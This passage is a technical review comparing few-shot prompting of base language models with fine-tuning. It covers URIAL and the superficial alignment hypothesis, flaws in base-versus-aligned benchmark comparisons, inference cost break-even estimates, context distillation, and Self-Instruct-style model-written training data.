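Choosing examples carefully worked better. Testing 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL and keeping the best raised Llama's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. Adding two more examples raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the aligned version. The examples were chosen by their MT-Bench scores, so some of the gain may be specific to that test.

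URIAL uses three examples, while a released model has gone through a company's entire post-training, so comparing them does not separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of data. To do so, Zhao and colleagues used the same SkillMix examples for prompting and for supervised fine-tuning. On the first turn, the two methods did almost equally well on Mistral 7B with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning kept improving with more. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score.

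Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn, even though its training examples had only one turn each. A prompted base model seems to copy the single-turn pattern of its examples, while fine-tuning on the same examples changes the model's behaviour more generally. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that released models lead on the first turn mainly because companies train them on far more data, including human preferences.

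### How much information does a base model lack?

The word "superficial" is vague, and critics have cited this as a weakness of the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that LIMA and URIAL show only that simple methods work to some degree. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be less superficial than the token comparisons suggest.

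Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a more precise version. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

which is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program contains whatever the developer adds, such as a compressed prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters. On this definition, the hypothesis is that short programs are enough for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

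A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, while none of the three base models scored above 29.6% unaided. Prompts generally gave the best results at the smallest program sizes, though the gains were modest, and training on some examples did better at medium sizes. The best score obtained from the base Olmo 3 7B on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, required a program of about 3 megabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference.

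A prompt can bring out much of what a base model knows, but a short prompt doesn't hold enough information to reach the model's best performance. The developers included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which could explain part of the change.

### Instructions in the pretraining data

GPT-3 learned from text people wrote before chatbots were common. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. The paper treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model and compares it to steel made before the first nuclear tests.

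Some developers deliberately include instructions in pretraining. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes turning ordinary documents into pairs of text labeled "Instruction:" and "Answer:", then pretraining models with 1.8 billion parameters on them. The larger set of pairs has about 300 billion tokens. A model trained this way has only been trained to predict the next token, so it is still a base model by the usual definition, but it has trained on far more answers to instructions than InstructGPT had. Many developers also end pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which *Position* (2025) describes as using a smaller amount of better text, often on mathematics or code.

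This might be why the base Mistral 7B did so well on MT-Bench without examples. Stronger ordinary pretraining could have had the same effect, and Zhao and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish the two explanations.

Recent base models still fail when a test assumes a format they don't know. In *ContractBench* (2026), where every task requires calling software tools, all ten base models scored 0%, including one with 72 billion parameters. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when given special chat markers. These failures show that post-training teaches the formats, but they provide little evidence about whether a prompt with solved examples in a suitable layout could do the same.

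### Base models that beat aligned ones at mathematics

In January 2026, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, reported that base models often did better than their aligned versions. They gave each model 20 attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@20. These are four of their results on GSM8K, with the base model's score first:

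| Model | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 |

The researchers conclude that aligned models rely more on examples. But the two groups took different tests:

- **Attempts.** Each base model began its 20 attempts with 20 different first tokens. The aligned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the 20th power. A token twice as likely as another becomes about a million times as likely, so many of the 20 attempts would have been nearly the same.
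- **Answer format.** The aligned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then picked out their answers.

The difference in attempts matters a great deal for pass@20. A model that is right one time in five, independently each time, solves

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%$$

of problems by this measure. A model that is right 90% of the time but always repeats its answer scores only 90%.

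Repetition can't explain scores as low as 67%, however, because eight examples raised them to about 96%, apparently with the same sampling. Answer format is the likelier cause. The aligned Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scored lower without examples than the aligned Qwen3 0.6B, at 84.8%. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 95.2% of the much harder problems in Math-500 but only 69.9% of these grade-school ones. Something other than mathematical ability must have lowered the large models' scores, as a scoring error did in Cheng and colleagues' GSM8K tests. Munjal and colleagues did not rerun the test with a common format, so the role of format remains an inference.

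On Math-500, the choice of grading software alone changed the result. The base Qwen3 14B led its aligned version by 10.8 points with one grader and by 0.8 with another. The aligned Kimi K2 led its base model by 0.4 points with one grader and trailed it by 0.4 with the other.

The base models' lead on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, is harder to dismiss because it mostly remained when the prompt included a solved example. Kimi K2's base version scored 89.4% and its aligned version 74.8%. Much of this lead may come from the base models' more varied attempts. Many medical scores are small whole numbers, and 20 random guesses among ten possible values would include the right one 88% of the time. Consistent with this, the base Qwen3 0.6B scored 93.3% on diagnosis without examples, while the aligned Kimi K2 scored 68.3%. The published results may also contain an error, since two unrelated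 base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories.

These results are therefore poor evidence that alignment damages reasoning. They do show that large base models can usually solve a grade-school problem in at least one of 20 varied attempts, which fits the view that much of the ability comes from pretraining. But a user who sees only one answer needs the model to be right on the first attempt.

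### What a fair comparison would require

Munjal and colleagues leave identical sampling for both groups to future work. That would help, but a fair test of prompting against fine-tuning on recent models would need several other controls:

- Both methods should start from the same base model. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) does this by fine-tuning public base models itself instead of using the companies' aligned versions.
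- Researchers should know what the base model read. The developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data, so it is possible to look for instructions and chat in them, and to test the model before and after mid-training.
- Each model should get a layout it can read. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* gave the base model plain text and the aligned one chat markers, and suggests that few-shot prompting the base model in a matching format would be cleaner.
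- The models should have the same number of attempts and the same method of extracting answers. Researchers should tune the temperature for each on separate questions and report how often a single attempt is right.
- The prompt and the training set should draw on the same examples, including some conversations with follow-up questions.

Testing both models with and without examples would also help separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training. Zhao and colleagues come closest to this design because they used the same examples for both methods. But they used Mistral and Llama models, and outsiders can't check how many instructions those models had already been trained on.

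## What does each method cost, and can the two be combined?

A few-shot prefix needs no training, but the model has to process it on every call. Fine-tuning costs more up front but adds nothing to each call, so it becomes cheaper once the model serves enough requests. Developers can combine the two by training a model to answer without a prompt as it would with one, or by using a few-shot prompted model to generate training data.

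### The break-even point

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. At the same size of 175 billion parameters, the SFT run took 4.9 (0.13% of the pretraining figure) and the PPO-ptx run took 60 (1.6%).

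By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. A prefix of 1,000 tokens, about the length of URIAL, therefore costs

$$2 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times 1{,}000 = 3.5 \times 10^{14}$$

operations per call. The number of calls at which the prefix has cost as much as the SFT run is

$$\frac{4.9 \times 8.64 \times 10^{19}}{3.5 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.2 \text{ million}$$

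and for the PPO-ptx run it is about 15 million. An app that makes 10,000 calls a day would take four months to reach 1.2 million and four years to reach 15 million. At a million calls a day, spread over all of a provider's customers, 15 million takes about two weeks.

The prefix is also long compared with a typical request. In the SFT data, a customer's prompt and its answer averaged 241 tokens in total, so adding a 1,000-token prefix would make a call of that length about five times as expensive.

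Fine-tuning can save much more computation if it lets a smaller model replace a larger one. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 with a prefix, and the smaller model needs almost 700 times fewer operations on an average request. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in alignment was more cost-effective at the time than training larger models, at least for the kinds of request their customers made.

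### What the calculation leaves out

The figures of 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days cover only the final training runs. OpenAI also paid about 40 labelers, trained reward models and tried many settings that it didn't use. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and all the training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what training GPT-3 did, but don't give the fraction. If the whole project cost ten times as much as the PPO-ptx run, the break-even point would be 150 million calls.

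The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. For GPT-3 with a 1,000-token prefix, attention adds only about 1% to the computation, though its share grows with the length of the prompt.

Storing the model's intermediate results for the prefix makes a much bigger difference. A fixed prefix always comes first, so these results are the same on every call, and software can compute them once and reuse them. This removes most of the cost per call and could mean that many developers never reach the break-even point. However, the stored results take up memory. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each layer keeps two lists of 12,288 numbers for every token. For 1,000 tokens that is about 2.4 billion numbers, or 4.7 gigabytes at two bytes each. Many users can share one copy, but only if they all have the same prefix. Han's method, which retrieves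 new examples for each request, would benefit much less.

### Window space, revision and access

A prefix also takes up room in the context window. In GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, a 1,000-token prefix leaves 1,048 for the instruction, any accompanying document and the answer. Anthropic's fourteen conversations left only about 1,500 of 8,192 tokens, judging by how much other text Askell and colleagues could fit beside them. Newer models have largely removed this problem for short prefixes, since 1,000 tokens is less than 1% of a 128,000-token window.

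Prefixes are much easier to revise than fine-tuned models. A developer who wants shorter answers can shorten the examples and see the result on the next call, or give each customer a different prefix on the same model. With a fine-tuned model, the developer may have to collect new answers, train again and check that nothing else has got worse. People can also read a prefix to see what the model has been shown, but they can't read a change to billions of parameters in the same way.

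Anyone who can send text to a model can use a prefix, but fine-tuning requires access to the weights (the model's parameters) or a provider that will run the training as a service.

### Training a model to do without its prompt

Askell and colleagues wanted to keep the effect of their prompt without its running costs. Fine-tuning on the fourteen conversations themselves would not do this well, because the dataset is tiny and, as with the list of numbers from 1 to 63, training on a text differs from having it in the prompt. Their alternative, context distillation, trains the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original model makes with it. The loss is

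$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large corpus, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions match.

To take invented numbers, suppose that after a request to explain the moon landing, the original model starts an explanation 70% of the time with the prompt and 10% of the time without it. Otherwise it writes another request. At the start of training the loss is

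$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.1} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.9} \approx 1.03$$

and it falls to zero as the model in training learns to start an explanation 70% of the time unprompted. Nobody has to write an answer, because the prompted model supplies the targets.

Askell and colleagues put the prompt before text samples, half from general pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They recorded the 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most likely next tokens at each position, then trained models of every size to match those predictions. The smaller models therefore learned from a larger model as well as from the prompt.

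Distillation reduced toxicity about as much as the prompt did and worked about as well on many of the other tests. The distilled model also did better than the model fine-tuned on the conversations, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers gave both a short prompt of two conversations.

Contractors judging the models preferred the prompted one to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation made the model worse. Cutting the prompt to a single conversation had a similar effect, with the shorter version winning 44% of comparisons at 13 billion parameters and 47% at 52 billion. A developer who mainly wants to save tokens might therefore try a shorter prompt before training anything.

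### Later results on context distillation

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) measured how much of a task instruction a model could absorb through distillation. The paper tested an 11-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, on ten tasks scored with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The model scored 43.4 when given a description of the task and four examples, two of them showing wrong answers. Given only the input, such as a film review without instructions, it scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 afterwards. Distillation recovered about three-quarters of the benefit of the description and examples, using one-eleventh as many tokens.

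A developer can revise a distilled prompt by distilling again. Snell and colleagues trained a model to link four tasks to index numbers, then shuffled the numbers and repeated the training. The model did the newly assigned task with 70% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original model with the instructions in its prompt. This worked properly only when the training data paired every number with every kind of input. Otherwise, the model largely ignored the number and inferred the task from the input.

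Upadhayaya, Osti and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient LLM Context Distillation* that distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in earlier published results. But the comparison is not very informative, because their models had at most 2.7 billion parameters and many of the scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In the original method, the model in training learns from text it didn't write. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, instead have it write its own answer without the prompt. A frozen copy that can see the prompt then gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the model towards them. The researchers tried this with system prompts for medical questions and for detecting harmful content. These were the percentages of correct answers:

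| Test and aligned model | No prompt | Prompt | Original distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Harmful content, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Harmful content, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
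| Harmful content, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Both kinds of distillation beat the prompt in every row, even though they only train a model to imitate a prompted one. This is probably because the distilled models were trained on questions from the same datasets as the tests, while the prompted models were not. A fairer comparison would have included some of those training questions, with answers, in the prompt. With 500 test questions, the on-policy version's lead over the original method is often small enough to be due to chance.

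A distilled model can also do worse when given its old prompt again. Wang, Chen and colleagues found this in 8 of 14 settings after on-policy distillation (*When Context Returns*, 2026). Llama 3.2 3B answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without the prompt and 65.3% with it, and the prompt turned 15.7% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Random sampling can't explain this, because the model always chose its most likely token on these questions. Training controls only what the model does without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can change.

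As with GPT-3's prompts on aligned models, text that helped the original model harms the one trained to do without it. But on one navigation game, restoring the prompt raised the win rate from 73.4% to 86.5%, presumably because the model hadn't fully absorbed the prompt. Penalizing the model for answering differently with and without the prompt reduced the number of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 settings. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may vary between runs.

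### Using GPT-3 to write its own training data

Context distillation still needs someone to write a good prompt for the behaviour they want. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used few-shot prompts to produce a varied set of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. They began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one solved case, and proceeded as follows:

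1. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and had it write more.
2. With another few-shot prompt, they had GPT-3 decide whether each new instruction was a classification task.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer for each instruction. For classification it wrote the possible labels first and then an input to fit each label, because otherwise it favoured one label. Asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, for example, it mostly wrote correct ones.
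4. Software discarded instructions that closely resembled existing ones or mentioned things like images, along with faulty cases such as answers that just repeated the input. The remaining tasks went back into the pool for the next round.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 solved cases. In a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on all of this data through OpenAI's service cost $338.

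On 119 unfamiliar language tasks, the fine-tuned model scored 39.9 on ROUGE-L, compared with 6.8 for plain GPT-3 and 40.8 for text-davinci-001, an early commercial InstructGPT. GPT-3 scored so low partly because it often kept writing after it had answered, and the researchers didn't cut off the extra text. A few-shot prefix and a stopping rule would have closed some of the gap without any training.

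On 252 new requests that users might make, such as writing emails, the share of acceptable answers was only 5 percentage points lower than for text-davinci-001. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-001 on human demonstrations without PPO, so this result does not measure the gap with the PPO-ptx models that labelers liked best. Later InstructGPT models did better in the same test.

The quality of the answers seems to have limited the method more than the number of instructions did. Performance almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, but it improved by 10 percentage points when Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and had a stronger model, text-davinci-003, rewrite the answers. GPT-3 learned so much from data with so many errors, which suggests that it was mainly learning to respond to the request and then stop.

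### Model-written data since Self-Instruct

*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) notes that Alpaca, one of the models LIMA was compared with, used Self-Instruct to write its questions and text-davinci-003 to answer them. This is cheap for the developer, but it depends on human feedback that OpenAI had already paid for. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) avoided relying on a stronger model. They took human-written web pages, had a lightly fine-tuned model write an instruction that each page might answer, and had it select the best pairs for further training. *FineInstructions* does something similar at pretraining scale.

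Models can now also write the prompt for context distillation. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3 8B solve mathematics problems and draw general lessons from its solutions, without telling it which were correct. Its accuracy on new problems was 75.1% with neither in the prompt, 70.5% with the raw solutions, and 77.4% with the lessons. Distilling the lessons into the model raised its accuracy to 79.7%. The lessons could be up to 16,384 tokens long, eight times GPT-3's context window, and after distillation they no longer had to be in the prompt.
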